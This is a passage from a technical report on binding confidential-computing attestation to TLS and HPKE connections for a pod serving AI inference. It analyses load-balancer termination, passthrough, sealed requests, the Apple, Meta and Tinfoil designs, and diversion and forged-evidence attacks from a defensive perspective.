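The charter also calls for formal analysis in parallel with the specification. The rule about messages and keys excludes the researchers' proposed fix for evidence in the handshake, because that fix changes CertificateVerify and derives a new value from the handshake secret. Exported authenticators fit the rule because they leave the handshake unchanged.

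Early attestation has had more trouble. Its first version added a new handshake message. In January 2026, Rescorla posted *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter* to the group's mailing list. A later revision moved the evidence into an extension and separated the binder from the key schedule, expressly to meet the charter. When Sheffer asked the group to adopt the draft in March, Sardar objected that it still modified the key schedule, because the constant it started from counts as a secret in TLS 1.3. The next revision replaced the disputed function.

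Sardar later complained that the binder contains no shared secret. This is consistent with the earlier objection, though the two seem opposed. Sardar thinks evidence in the handshake can't be secure without changes that the charter forbids, so the group should send it after the handshake.

He also argues that early attestation breaks the rule on privacy. The server sends its evidence before the client authenticates, so anyone who connects can read details such as the firmware version and look for known flaws. With an exported authenticator, the server can require the client to authenticate first. Sheffer and colleagues suggest sending a verifier's result that reveals only selected details. The objection matters less for a public service like inference.example, whose operator wants strangers to check its software.

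The chairs decided in March that the group should first adopt its use-case document, then compare the protocols against it. Six people in the room thought that document was ready, nobody disagreed, and 13 had no opinion. Only 7 of 26 had read the latest early-attestation draft.

The document list in IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* shows that the group had adopted only the use-cases document by late September 2026. The documents on early attestation and exported authenticators were still individual drafts, which anyone may submit and which do not commit the IETF to anything. They were last revised on 20 and 19 September, respectively. A developer who implements either draft now should use exactly the same version at both ends, because a change to a label or an input gives the pod and the client different binders.

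## What does a client learn when a load balancer ends TLS outside the pod?

Evidence bound to a connection is useful only if the connection reaches the pod. In many clusters, it ends at a load balancer or proxy, which decrypts the traffic, decides where to send it and opens a second connection to the pod. The operator can then read the contract without attacking anything, because the load balancer decrypts traffic as part of its normal operation.

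### From the web address to the pod

A request to inference.example may pass through six stages. A small service might skip the content delivery network or combine two of the others.

| Stage | What it does | Can TLS end here? | What its operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | Gives the agent an IP address for the name | No | Choose which machine the agent contacts |
| Content delivery network (CDN) | Answers from a server near the user, caches pages and blocks attacks | Yes, and it usually does | Read, change and store requests and answers |
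| Cloud load balancer | Spreads connections across the cluster | Yes | Read and change everything if TLS ends here, otherwise only delay, drop or redirect it |
| Ingress controller or gateway | Chooses a service by host name or path | Yes | The same as the load balancer |
| Kubernetes Service | Gives a group of identical pods one internal address | No | Choose which pod gets the connection |
| Pod | Runs the software | Yes | Nothing more than delay or drop traffic, if TLS ends inside the guest |

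Every stage before the one that ends TLS handles only encrypted data, and later stages receive whatever that stage sends on. Envoy Gateway's *TLS Termination for TCP* describes a proxy that forwards the decrypted bytes over plain TCP, so anyone on the cluster's network could read them. Some gateways can encrypt the traffic again before sending it to the pod. This keeps out eavesdroppers between the gateway and the pod, but the gateway can still read the data. The client can't tell which of these happens, because its connection looks the same in both cases.

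Ending TLS outside the pod is a standard option on commercial platforms. In the setup described in Google Cloud's *Secure traffic for GKE Ingress*, the developer names the website's certificates in the cluster's configuration, and the cloud load balancer uses them to end TLS. NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration* places the confidential pod behind whatever gateway or load balancer the platform already has. The pod looks like an ordinary HTTPS service to the rest of the platform, but an HTTPS address doesn't show a client where the encryption ends.

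An ingress controller is usually a pod too, but Arm's *Confidential Containers* counts every pod outside the TEE as untrusted.

### Valid evidence and an exposed contract

Suppose the developer publishes the pod's evidence at `https://inference.example/attestation`, and the cloud load balancer ends TLS. The pod has its own TLS identity key for the second leg. The agent does the following before it sends the contract:

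1. The agent connects to inference.example. The load balancer presents a valid web certificate for that name and completes the handshake.
2. The agent requests the evidence and includes a new nonce.
3. The load balancer decrypts the request and forwards it over its own TLS connection to the pod.
4. The pod hashes its public key together with the nonce, obtains evidence with this hash as report data, and returns the evidence and the public key.
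5. The load balancer passes the answer to the agent unchanged.
6. The agent verifies the processor's signature and the measurements. It hashes the public key from the answer with its own nonce and finds that the result matches the report data.
7. The agent sends the contract over the same connection. The load balancer decrypts it and forwards it to the pod.

The agent correctly verified that a genuine pod running the published software answered a moment ago, and that pod will write the summary. But the load balancer can also read the contract and any password or access token in the request, and it could alter the summary on its way back.

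The agent did not compare the key in the report data, which belongs to the pod, with the key in the certificate from step 1, which belongs to the load balancer. The two keys would not have matched. The agent did compare a key in step 6, but it took that key from the answer, so the check only confirmed that the answer was consistent with itself. It should have taken the key from its own TLS library.

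This is the relay attack on a nonce-only binder, carried out by a machine that may be working exactly as its owner intended.

If the pod accepts only unencrypted requests behind the load balancer, it has no TLS key to put in the report data. The agent then has nothing to compare, so checks at the `/attestation` address cannot show who reads the contract.

### Bound evidence stops the connection

An RA-TLS client in the same position would never send the contract. It requires evidence in the handshake certificate, and the load balancer's web certificate contains none. The load balancer could copy the pod's evidence into a new certificate, but the hash in the report data wouldn't match the new certificate's key. It could present the pod's certificate, but it couldn't sign the handshake without the pod's private key. In each case the client *fails closed*, meaning it closes the connection instead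 of continuing without protection.

A binder made from an exporter value has the same effect, because the load balancer's two TLS connections have different exporter values. An HTTP proxy may interrupt the exchange before the agent compares these values. In the transport that Reddy and Tschofenig propose, the client first asks the server to open a special HTTP stream. A proxy that doesn't support such streams should return an error, and the client must treat any answer other than success as a failure. If the proxy reports success but doesn't supply the server's list of attestation methods, a client that requires attestation must also close the connection.

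The two kinds of binder give different results when the pod and the load balancer share a key. An operator might install the same web certificate and private key in both so that either can answer for inference.example. The load balancer can then present the pod's certificate and sign the handshake, and the hash in the report data is correct. All five RA-TLS checks therefore pass, even though nobody stole the key. The exporter values still differ, so the second kind of binder detects the load balancer.

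Failing closed protects the contract, but the agent gets no summary. For the service to work, the developer has to end TLS in the pod or run the terminating proxy inside a TEE.

### TLS passthrough

With TLS passthrough, the load balancer forwards encrypted traffic to the pod without decrypting it. The simplest version works at layer 4, forwarding TCP connections using only IP addresses and port numbers. Kubernetes' Gateway API, a standard format for configuring how traffic enters a cluster, has a rule for this called TCPRoute, which became stable on 30 June 2026, according to Kubernetes' *Gateway API v1.6* (2026). A TCPRoute ignores the server name, so each service needs its own port or address.

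TLSRoute lets many services share a port. Gateway API's *GEP-2643*, the design document for this rule, describes how a request travels in passthrough mode:

1. DNS gives the client the gateway's address.
2. The client sends ClientHello, with the server name unencrypted in the Server Name Indication field.
3. The gateway reads the name and looks for a TLSRoute that matches it.
4. The gateway forwards the connection, still encrypted, to a pod behind the service named in the route.

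The pod answers the ClientHello, and the agent completes the handshake with the pod. The gateway needs no certificate. TLSRoute became stable in February, and Kubernetes' *Gateway API v1.5* (2026) states that in this mode the gateway has no access to private keys or unencrypted data. For the contract service, the important part of the gateway's configuration could look like this:

```
listeners:
- name: contracts
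  hostname: inference.example
  protocol: TLS
  port: 443
  tls:
    mode: Passthrough
```

The last line can also be `mode: Terminate`, which makes the gateway decrypt the traffic and forward it as plain text. Gateway API's *TLSRoute* requires an explicit choice of mode. Otherwise, a developer who left out `mode` could have ended up with termination.

The gateway's TLS configuration belongs to the cluster, so the untrusted operator controls it. The operator can switch from passthrough to termination by changing one word, or keep a broad passthrough rule and add a terminating rule for inference.example alone. On a gateway that supports both modes on one port, the more specific name takes precedence. The pod's evidence doesn't cover this configuration, because the gateway is outside the guest. A documented passthrough setting therefore doesn't prove to the agent that its connection ends in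 the pod. Passthrough lets a TLS connection reach the pod, and the agent detects termination elsewhere by comparing keys or exporter values.

Every stage in front of the gateway must also pass TLS through. If a CDN ends TLS first, the gateway forwards the CDN's connection to the pod, and the agent still sees the CDN's certificate.

### What passthrough costs

A gateway that can't decrypt traffic can't do several jobs that operators usually give it:

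- It can't send `/summaries` and `/translations` to different services, because the path is encrypted. The developer needs a separate host name for each, or a router inside the pod.
- It can't inspect requests for attacks. A web filter would have to run in the guest, where the client must trust it too.
- It can't cache answers.
- It can't check a service's health by looking at its traffic, and it can't manage certificates on the service's behalf. Phala's *TLS Passthrough* lists both drawbacks, as well as harder debugging.
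- It may be unable to give the pod the client's IP address. The TLSRoute design leaves out the PROXY protocol, which proxies commonly use for this purpose.
- It can't route HTTP/3 with a TLSRoute, because HTTP/3 runs over QUIC instead of TCP.

Losing the cache does no harm for a confidential contract, since nobody else should receive the same answer. The missing web filter matters more on a public service, because strangers can flood it with malformed requests.

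Even with passthrough, everyone on the path can see the server name, both ends' IP addresses, the amount of data sent in each direction and the timing. The operator could infer that the agent sent a document of about forty pages and got back a short answer. A service that sends its summary a few words at a time reveals more, because the size of each packet depends on the words in it. Padding can hide some of this but adds traffic.

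Encrypted ClientHello, a TLS extension, hides the server name from observers. But a gateway that routes by server name must be able to read it, and the Gateway API's designers list support for the extension only as a longer-term goal.

Routing by server name also rules out some older attestation designs. Sardar notes that several of them misuse existing TLS fields to carry the attestation nonce. Cocos AI's former handshake put the nonce in the server name field, so a gateway with a route for inference.example would have found no match and dropped the connection.

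### Passthrough in Contrast and dstack

Contrast ends TLS inside the guest, in the application or a sidecar proxy. By default, the sidecar accepts only clients with a certificate from Contrast's certificate authority. An ordinary load balancer that ends the agent's TLS connection has no such certificate, so the sidecar rejects the load balancer's connection.

That default would also reject the agent. For a port that outsiders use, Edgeless Systems documents the setting `web#8080#false`, which drops the requirement for a client certificate but still makes the proxy present its own certificate chain. The setting is meant for outsiders who want to verify the deployment, and they can check the chain against an authority certificate obtained during that verification. With this setting, a load balancer that ends TLS could connect to the pod, but it couldn't show the agent a certificate from that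 chain. An agent that also accepted any ordinary web certificate for inference.example wouldn't notice that the load balancer had substituted its own certificate. Writing `true` instead of `false` exempts the port from the proxy's TLS.

dstack is an open-source framework for running containers in Intel TDX guests, and Phala's cloud service uses it. Its gateway normally ends TLS, but a client can select passthrough through the server name. The address has the form `<app-id>-<port>s`, followed by the gateway's domain, and the "s" after the port number tells the gateway to forward the connection without decrypting it. Phala describes the benefit as "Zero gateway trust", since the gateway can neither inspect nor modify the traffic.

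This is true only if the client checks the pod's key. The address is in the gateway's own domain, so a dishonest gateway could ignore the "s" and present a valid web certificate for the name, which a browser would accept. Phala also advises developers to pass certificate data to the application in encrypted environment variables. If that data includes the private key, the developer has a copy, and RA-TLS no longer shows that only the guest can use the key.

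Even with passthrough, a client may reach different pods on different connections, because a TLSRoute can spread them over several copies of a service. If each copy generates its own key, the client may find a different key whenever it reconnects, so it has to check the evidence on every new connection.

### An ingress inside a TEE

If the developer needs path routing or wants ordinary browsers to connect, the proxy can keep ending TLS as long as it also runs in a TEE. The proxy can read the plaintext, so the client needs evidence about the proxy as well as the pod.

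dstack's gateway works this way by default. Phala's *Network Security* describes the arrangement, which has an attested connection on each side of the gateway:

1. The gateway runs in its own TDX guest, where it generates its TLS key and obtains a web certificate.
2. When an application's guest starts, it and the gateway exchange evidence, and each verifies the other.
3. Only then do they exchange keys for a WireGuard tunnel, an encrypted link between the two guests.
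4. A client connects to the gateway over ordinary TLS. The gateway decrypts the request in protected memory and sends it through the tunnel to the application.

The host sees only encrypted data on both legs. The mutual check in step 2 is essential because the host gives each application guest the address of the gateway to use, and without the check it could supply the address of its own proxy. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) lists the gateway address among the values that the host's management software sets.

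The client can verify less than with passthrough because its TLS connection ends at the gateway, and it can match only the gateway's evidence to that connection. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough of dstack, describes users as "delegating verification" to the gateway. The application can also produce evidence on demand, including a nonce from the client, but this evidence reaches the client through the gateway, as in the contract example. It shows that the application exists, but the client still depends on the gateway's code to send the contract to that application.

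### What the client has to trust

According to Phala, its customers still need to trust their own application code, Intel's hardware and the certificate authorities. The gateway isn't on that list because its operator can't read its memory. The threat model in *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) is more explicit. It assumes that developers and administrators may be malicious, but that the gateway, the guest operating system, the key service and the contracts that govern software updates are correctly implemented.

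The second list is closer to what the agent needs. A faulty gateway could send the contract to the wrong application, accept an application it should have rejected, or write the decrypted request to a log. It also handles traffic for many applications, so one flaw could expose all of them.

The gateway has had limited outside review. Two zkSecurity consultants spent about three weeks on dstack in May and June 2025. The components they list are the RA-TLS code, the guest agent, a setup tool and the files that make up the operating system image, but not the gateway. dstack describes the framework as audited, but the audit is much stronger evidence for how its guests create RA-TLS certificates than for how its gateway routes requests.

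The agent also can't tell from the address which software will answer. The gateway gives each application a subdomain that contains its ID. By default, this ID comes from a hash of the application's configuration, but zkSecurity notes that it stays the same when the developer later updates the configuration. The agent could recognise the ID and reach a newer version that it has never examined. It must rely on the update rules, or obtain evidence from the application and compare the current measurements.

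### Checking the gateway's key

Phala's *Domain Attestation* gives commands for verifying a gateway. The gateway publishes a file with its current certificate, its present and past public keys, and an Intel quote for each key. The report data is a hash of the key with a short label in front:

```
report data = SHA-512("zt-cert:" || public key)
```

The label prevents a hash made for another purpose from being accepted as a hash of a certificate key. The commands open a TLS connection to the gateway, extract the public key from the certificate it presents, and compare that key with the one in the published certificate. The client in the contract example did not check the key on its connection this way.

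The commands compare the key from the connection with the key in the published certificate, then check the quote for the first key in the list. They never compare the connection's key with that listed key, so a dishonest proxy could pass both steps by publishing its own certificate next to a genuine gateway's keys and quotes. An automated client should find the key from its connection in the list, then verify the quote for that entry.

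The test connection goes to a special gateway address, while the contract goes to the application's address, so an operator could send the test connection to the genuine gateway and the contract to its own server. The client must therefore take the key from the connection that will carry the contract. These quotes also contain no nonce from the client, so they may be old.

Phala offers a second arrangement for developers with their own domain. A component called dstack-ingress manages the certificate inside the application's own guest, so TLS ends there and no separate gateway has the plain text. The guest publishes its certificate, a file of hashes, and a quote that contains the hash of that file. A client can use these to trace the certificate on its connection all the way to the quote. Phala's sample command searches the entire quote for the hash, but a client should look only in the report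 data field.

For the contract service, passthrough to the pod is the better choice, because the agent is a program that can check evidence itself and the service has little use for caching or routing at the edge. An attested ingress suits a service whose users have only a browser, provided someone has reviewed the gateway's code as carefully as the application's. If the operator ends TLS at an ordinary load balancer, the client can still encrypt the request separately for the pod, as in Cohere's *Security Model*, where the load balancer carries only ciphertext.

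## Can a request stay sealed to the pod when TLS ends earlier?

If the agent encrypts the contract with the pod's key before sending it over TLS, a load balancer that ends TLS gets the contract only as ciphertext. The load balancer can still choose a pod and forward the request. This requires the evidence to cover the encryption key, and the agent must use that key for every request.

### An attested encryption key

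In the contract example, the exchange could go as follows:

1. As in RA-TLS, the guest generates a key pair when it starts and obtains evidence that contains a hash of the public key. This key pair is for encryption instead of signatures.
2. The pod publishes the public key and the evidence.
3. The agent fetches both. It verifies the evidence and compares the hash of the key with the report data.
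4. The agent encrypts the contract to this key and sends the result over ordinary TLS.
5. The load balancer forwards the ciphertext. The pod decrypts it and encrypts the summary so that only the agent can read it.

It doesn't matter who delivers the key in step 3. An operator that relays the genuine key and evidence can't decrypt anything with them, and if it substitutes its own key, the hash won't match. This prevents the problem in the `/attestation` example, where the agent checked one key and encrypted to another.

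RA-TLS's assumptions about the private key still apply. Also, the guest must not decrypt requests for outside callers, or the operator could send it the ciphertext and get back the plaintext.

### Hybrid Public Key Encryption

Public-key encryption is too slow for long documents, so most designs use it only to agree on a key for a faster cipher. *RFC 9180*, by Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues, specifies a general way to do this, called Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE). Wood's *HPKE* lists Encrypted ClientHello among the protocols that use it.

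Suppose the pod's private key is a number *k* and its public key is *gᵏ*. With Diffie–Hellman, HPKE works like this:

1. **Encapsulation.** The agent picks a new secret number *e* and computes *gᵉᵏ* from the pod's public key. It will send *gᵉ*, the *encapsulated key*, with the message.
2. **Key derivation.** The agent hashes *gᵉᵏ* with the two public values and derives an encryption key, a starting nonce and an exporter secret. It also mixes in a string called `info`, which names the purpose.
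3. **Sealing.** The agent encrypts the contract with a cipher that adds an authentication tag. If anyone changes the ciphertext, decryption fails.
4. **Opening.** The pod computes *gᵉᵏ* from *gᵉ* and its own *k*, derives the same keys and decrypts.

The agent needs no reply from the pod before it seals the contract, so one message is enough once it has the key.

HPKE encrypts in one direction. For the answer, Thomson and Wood, in *RFC 9458*, derive a second key from the same exchange:

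```
secret = context.Export("message/bhttp response", length)
salt   = encapsulated key || response nonce
prk    = Extract(salt, secret)
key    = Expand(prk, "key", key length)
nonce  = Expand(prk, "nonce", nonce length)
```

The pod picks the response nonce at random and sends it with the sealed answer. Only the agent, which knows *e*, and the pod, which knows *k*, can compute `secret`. An answer that decrypts correctly therefore came from someone with the pod's private key, so a load balancer can't forge or alter the summary. The agent gets this assurance only after it sends the request, rather than before as in TLS, but nobody else can open the contract in the meantime.

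Anyone can seal a message to a public key, so basic HPKE doesn't identify the sender. Barnes and colleagues also define variants that authenticate the sender with a shared secret or a private key. An application can also put a password or access token inside the sealed message.

### Who asks and who answers

Sealing the contract hides its contents but not the agent's IP address. *Oblivious HTTP*, the protocol that Thomson and Wood specify, hides the address by adding a relay:

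1. The client seals a complete HTTP request to the public key of a *gateway*.
2. It sends the sealed request to the relay, which sees the client's address but can't open the request.
3. The relay forwards the request from its own address.
4. The gateway opens the request and passes it to the target server, then seals the answer and returns it through the relay.

If the relay and the gateway don't share their records, neither can link a client to the content of its request. A cookie or login would undo this benefit because the gateway could recognise a returning client. Each request also becomes at least two HTTP requests.

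None of this shows what software opens the request. Thomson and Wood require the client to get the gateway's key in an authenticated form but don't specify how, and protection ends at the gateway. If the contract service ran its gateway outside the pod, the operator could read the contract but wouldn't know who had sent it. Sealing the contract to the pod without a relay would stop the operator from reading it but would reveal the sender. To get both protections, a service can use a relay and put the gateway's private key inside the attested guest.

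Sealing requests to a pod's key can also conflict with hiding who sent them. If the operator gives one client a key that nobody else receives, it can link every request sealed to that key to that client. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) includes a medium-severity finding that key rotation in Oblivious HTTP can de-anonymize users. This is harder to avoid when each pod generates its own key, because clients may then receive different keys in normal operation.

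### Apple, Meta and Tinfoil

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) and Tinfoil's *Encrypted HTTP Body Protocol* describe three deployed services that let outside machines route requests those machines can't read. The services use HPKE and attestation in different ways.

| | Apple | Meta | Tinfoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the private key is | In the server, protected by a security chip | In the guest, which generates a new key for each session | In the server, which loads a saved key or generates one |
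| What attests the key | A hardware certificate and measurements that match a public log | AMD SEV-SNP evidence with a hash of the key | Evidence for the TEE, which Tinfoil's client libraries check |
| How the client learns the key | The load balancer selects servers, and the device checks them | From an RA-TLS certificate | From `/.well-known/hpke-keys` |
| What intermediaries can read | Routing details and a single-use token | An anonymous token and the name of the service | Everything in the HTTP request except the body |

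Private Cloud Compute runs the parts of Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Its original servers use Apple's own chips rather than confidential pods. The device encrypts each request for servers whose software appears in a public log, and the load balancers that forward the request have no key to decrypt it. A third-party relay hides the device's IP address.

Outsiders can check some of what Apple's documents describe. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the client software on a Mac and an iPhone and found that it follows the published protocol, including the check of the server's attestation. They also found that requests contain a value that could link tokens from the same device. Apple's source code implies that this value goes only to the server that processes the request, so a user's anonymity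 depends on the attested software as well as the relay.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, where it runs on Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes keeping the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input, so that a flaw in the code that reads requests is less likely to expose a key. But evidence for the machine that holds the keys doesn't cover the machine that runs the model, so the key machine must check the model machine before letting it use a key. Apple has promised a fuller security guide later in 2026.

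According to the October 2026 version of Meta's white paper, the HPKE key in its service belongs to Meta's own gateway, which is outside the TEE, so HPKE doesn't seal messages to the TEE. The phone starts an RA-TLS handshake and wraps it in Oblivious HTTP. The gateway removes the wrapping, checks an anonymous token, selects a guest and forwards the TLS messages. The TLS connection ends inside the guest, so neither the gateway nor someone who stole its HPKE key could read the user's messages. The RA-TLS layer still has the weakness to stolen keys that its critics describe.

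The phone gets the gateway's key from Fastly, an outside company that also runs the relay. Meta signs the key, and the app verifies the signature with a built-in key. Fastly therefore can't substitute its own key, and Meta can't easily single out one user without Fastly's help. Some features send later traffic directly to the chosen guest, which may reveal the user's IP address to Meta but not the messages. NCC Group (2025), which reviewed the system, likewise attributed confidentiality, server authentication and attestation to RA-TLS, and treated Oblivious HTTP separately.

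Tinfoil, which runs AI models in TEEs, comes closest to the design for the contract service. Tinfoil's own client libraries fetch an HPKE key, verify that an attested TEE holds it, and encrypt the body of each request. The published examples for the bare protocol fetch a key from the server and encrypt to it without checking attestation. A developer who copied them without adding that check would encrypt to whatever key the operator supplied.

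### A sealed request sent twice

Unlike a TLS handshake, a request sealed with HPKE contains no fresh random value from the pod, so the operator can record the request and send it again, and the pod will decrypt it again.

The operator can't read the second answer, because it doesn't know *e*. If the request only asks for a summary, replaying it mainly wastes computing time and gives the operator another chance to measure the answer's length and timing. Replay is much worse if the request makes the pod do something, such as send an email or make a payment. The agent can put a unique identifier and an expiry time inside the sealed request, and the pod can keep a record of identifiers and refuse any request that repeats one. Pods that share a decryption key must also share this record.

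A token outside the encryption is not a reliable substitute. Apple attaches a single-use token to each request, but Dittmar and colleagues restored a used token from a backup and got answers with it two to five times before it stopped working. They attached it to new requests, so they didn't test whether a server would process an identical request twice, but the token check alone wouldn't reliably prevent that.

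### One key for many pods

If all copies of the contract service share a decryption key, the load balancer can send a request to any of them. But the key must leave the guest that generated it, and the copy that answers may not be the one whose evidence the agent checked. The agent then has to know that the measured software gives the key only to guests with acceptable measurements. An attacker who steals the key from one copy can decrypt requests to all of them.

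Giving each pod its own key avoids this, but then no other pod can answer a request if the chosen one is busy. In Apple's design, the client encrypts the request once with a random payload key, then encrypts that short key separately for each of several servers. Any of those servers can answer, but a compromised server can decrypt only the small share of requests addressed to it. The load balancer proposes the group of servers without knowing whose request it is, which makes it harder to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

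### A key stolen after the traffic was recorded

*Forward secrecy* means that someone who steals a long-term key can't use it to decrypt earlier traffic. TLS 1.3 with Diffie–Hellman has this property, but HPKE doesn't. The agent's *e* is new each time, but the pod's *k* stays the same, so anyone who steals *k* can decrypt every recorded request. They can also decrypt the answers, because the answers' keys come from the same exchange. http.dev's *Oblivious HTTP* gives the same warning about that protocol and recommends regular key rotation.

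The main disadvantage of sealing messages instead of ending TLS in the pod is that anyone who later gets the pod's key can decrypt saved requests. The load balancer handles every ciphertext, so an untrusted operator can easily keep copies and wait for a flaw that exposes the key. If the pod replaces its key every hour and erases the old one, a stolen key exposes at most an hour's traffic. Tinfoil's server software can generate a temporary key, but its examples load one from a file, which could leave years of requests exposed.

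Meta avoids the problem by running TLS inside the sealed channel, which adds a handshake. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) notes that forward secrecy limits a single successful attack to one TLS session, provided the attacker can't reuse the evidence. Forward secrecy doesn't protect against an attacker who breaks the key exchange, and Trail of Bits reported in 2025 that a future quantum computer could decrypt recordings of Meta's traffic. Tinfoil's protocol uses X25519, an elliptic-curve method with the same weakness.

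### Headers outside the encryption

Oblivious HTTP seals the whole request, including its path and headers. Tinfoil's protocol seals only the body, so proxies can route requests by the parts they can still read, as pkg.go.dev's *Encrypted HTTP Body Protocol (EHBP)* (2026) explains. A developer's proxy can also check a user's login, add the developer's access key and count requests without seeing the prompts.

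The proxy can change the headers as well as read them, according to Tinfoil. For the contract service, this creates several risks:

- A file name or client name in the web address reveals what the contract is about.
- If the path decides what the pod does with a document, the operator can send the contract to a different function.
- If an access token in a header identifies the user, the operator can copy it, attach a sealed request of its own and read the answer. On a service that stores documents, it might ask for all of that user's files.

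The agent should therefore put its credentials and any important instructions in the body. The body can also include a copy of the path, so that the pod can reject a request if the two versions differ.

Tinfoil's protocol can't encrypt the response to a request without a body, such as a GET request for a stored summary. If it did, the operator could replace the agent's encapsulated key with its own, and the pod would encrypt the summary for the operator. When the request has a sealed body, this substitution makes decryption fail. Tinfoil advises developers who need a private response to send at least a small body.

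### Answers sent in pieces

Language models usually send an answer a few words at a time. Basic Oblivious HTTP seals the answer as one unit, so the client can't check or read any of it until the whole answer arrives. Meta uses a draft extension that sends the answer in separate chunks. Tinfoil also encrypts each chunk separately and puts the chunk's length in front, unencrypted.

Intermediaries can therefore see the size and timing of the answer, as they can with TLS passthrough. Trail of Bits listed the unmasked size of model output among its findings on Meta's system.

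A proxy may also be able to cut the answer short. Tinfoil's protocol has no end marker, and the message ends when the HTTP stream ends. A load balancer that ends TLS controls that stream, so it could cut it after the summary's fourth paragraph and leave out a warning in the fifth. Every chunk the agent received would still decrypt correctly. The pod can put an end marker or the total length inside the encrypted text, so that the agent can treat an answer without one as incomplete.

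### Encryption code supplied by the operator

The agent runs installed client software, which the operator of the contract service can't change, but a person using a web page downloads the encryption code each time the page loads. Browsers don't let a page's code require a particular TLS key, so Tinfoil's chat page uses message encryption instead.

If the operator's load balancer also serves the page, it can send altered code that skips the evidence check or secretly sends a second copy of the text. The pod's evidence doesn't cover code running in the browser. Tinfoil suggests looking at the browser's network panel, which shows that the request is encrypted but not who holds the key.

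Encrypting messages in a web page protects them from the cluster's operator only if someone else serves the page, and the user must then trust that party. Installed software, such as the agent's client or a signed app, reduces this dependence because the operator can't replace the code on each visit.

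## How can a domain name or an issued certificate lead to the right pod?

Whether the agent ends TLS in the pod or seals the contract to the pod's key, it accepts any guest with the right measurements. Anyone who has the service's image can start such a guest on another machine. In a *diversion attack*, someone steers a client to a machine whose evidence is acceptable but which is not the one the client intended. A relay attack combines one machine's evidence with another's connection, but in a diversion both belong to the same wrong machine, so the public key, the nonce and the exporter value all match.

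### The wrong copy

On the IETF's TLS mailing list, Sardar gave the example of a customer who wants to reach a bank's website. If attestation replaces the web certificate, the customer learns that the other end runs the expected software, but not whether the bank operates it. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) adds that the measurements don't include the host name, so an attacker on the network can redirect a client to another data centre.

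Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that all guests with acceptable measurements deserve the same trust, and that a diversion matters only if it leads to a machine open to physical attack. This is reasonable if the measurements cover everything the client cares about, but often they don't. For example, the other copy may save its summaries to a different customer's storage, or run in a country where the client isn't allowed to send the contract.

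### The identity crisis paper

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, used ProVerif to look for such attacks in Intel's RA-TLS and in an IETF draft, since withdrawn, that puts a nonce in evidence made during the handshake. Sardar (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, describes the model, which has three keys:

- The *attestation key* belongs to the hardware and signs evidence.
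- The *ephemeral key* belongs to the guest, which signs the handshake with it and puts its hash in the evidence.
- The *long-term key* is in a security chip on the physical machine. A certificate from an authority ties it to the machine's identity.

The attacker controls the network and may have obtained any of these keys. The model assumes that the measurements are correct and that the client knows which ones to expect. It also treats the client and the verifier as one party, so, according to Sardar, it can find only some of the possible attacks.

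| Goal | RA-TLS | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the evidence | Holds | Holds |
| The evidence is fresh | Fails | Holds |
| The attacker doesn't know the client's traffic key | Holds | Holds |
| The client has authenticated the server | Fails | Fails |
| Both ends agree on all details of the attestation and the handshake | Fails | Fails |

Server authentication fails even if every key is safe. The 2024 analysis of RA-TLS found that it held in that case, but the newer goal also requires the client and the server to agree on the server's identity. Neither protocol uses the long-term key, so the client has no identity to check.

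The traffic key result limits the damage. As long as the attestation and ephemeral keys stay secret, an attacker who diverts the agent to somebody else's genuine guest can't read the contract in transit.

A second attack needs one leaked attestation key from any machine whose certificate is still valid. The attacker diverts the client to that machine and uses the key to sign whatever measurements the client expects. The client then sends its data to software the attacker chose. A hostile cloud provider has no reason to report the leak, so the processor's maker may never revoke the key.

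Sardar says in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a talk on the paper, that the IETF, its research arm and the attestation group of the Confidential Computing Consortium have acknowledged the diversion attacks.

### The proposed fix and its limit

The researchers recommend keeping ordinary authentication and adding attestation to it. The client would receive a web certificate that ties an identity to the long-term key, and evidence that ties measurements to the ephemeral key. An attacker with a leaked attestation key would then have to compromise the particular machine that the certificate names.

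TLS makes this awkward because CertificateVerify can prove possession of only one key. All five handshake changes that Sardar compared restore server authentication in the model. Exported authenticators need no such change because the client has already checked the ordinary certificate by the time it requests evidence.

The harder problem is who assigns the identity, which Sardar lists as an open question for confidential virtual machines. In the working group's use-case document, Mihalcea and colleagues ask designers to tie evidence to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gives the machine. In the contract example, that provider is the attacker. As the operator, it owns the machine and its security chip, so it could use the long-term key alongside forged evidence. Sardar acknowledges that in every public cloud, customers have to trust the provider about which machine they are using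 and where it is. The fix therefore protects better against outsiders than against the operator.

### Evidence signed with a stolen hardware key

Diversion becomes much more dangerous when the attacker can forge evidence. Sakurai explains how two physical attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, extract secrets. In both, the attacker puts a device between the processor and its memory modules and exploits memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. On Intel machines, the attestation key is in main memory, so these attacks can expose it. On AMD machines, a separate secure processor holds the key that signs attestation reports.

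An attacker who has extracted such a key no longer needs a guest. The attacker runs an ordinary server and, when the agent connects, signs evidence containing the published measurements and the hash of the server's own TLS key. The signature is valid and its certificate chain leads to the maker's root, so all five of the client's checks pass.

A better binder doesn't help here, because this attacker signs its own evidence and can put any secret from the agent's connection in the report data.

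Software updates don't remove the weakness either. According to Sakurai, fixing it requires new memory encryption hardware. TEE.fail also has no entry in the CVE catalogue (Sardar 2026), so a client that checks there for known vulnerabilities won't find it.

The IETF drafts pair attestation with ordinary certificates partly for this reason. Sheffer and colleagues warn that attestation alone is vulnerable to identity spoofing, especially when a whole class of hardware has an unpatched flaw. In the exported-authenticator draft, Sardar and colleagues forbid clients from accepting evidence in place of certificate validation. An attacker with a stolen hardware key therefore also needs a certificate for inference.example and the matching private key.

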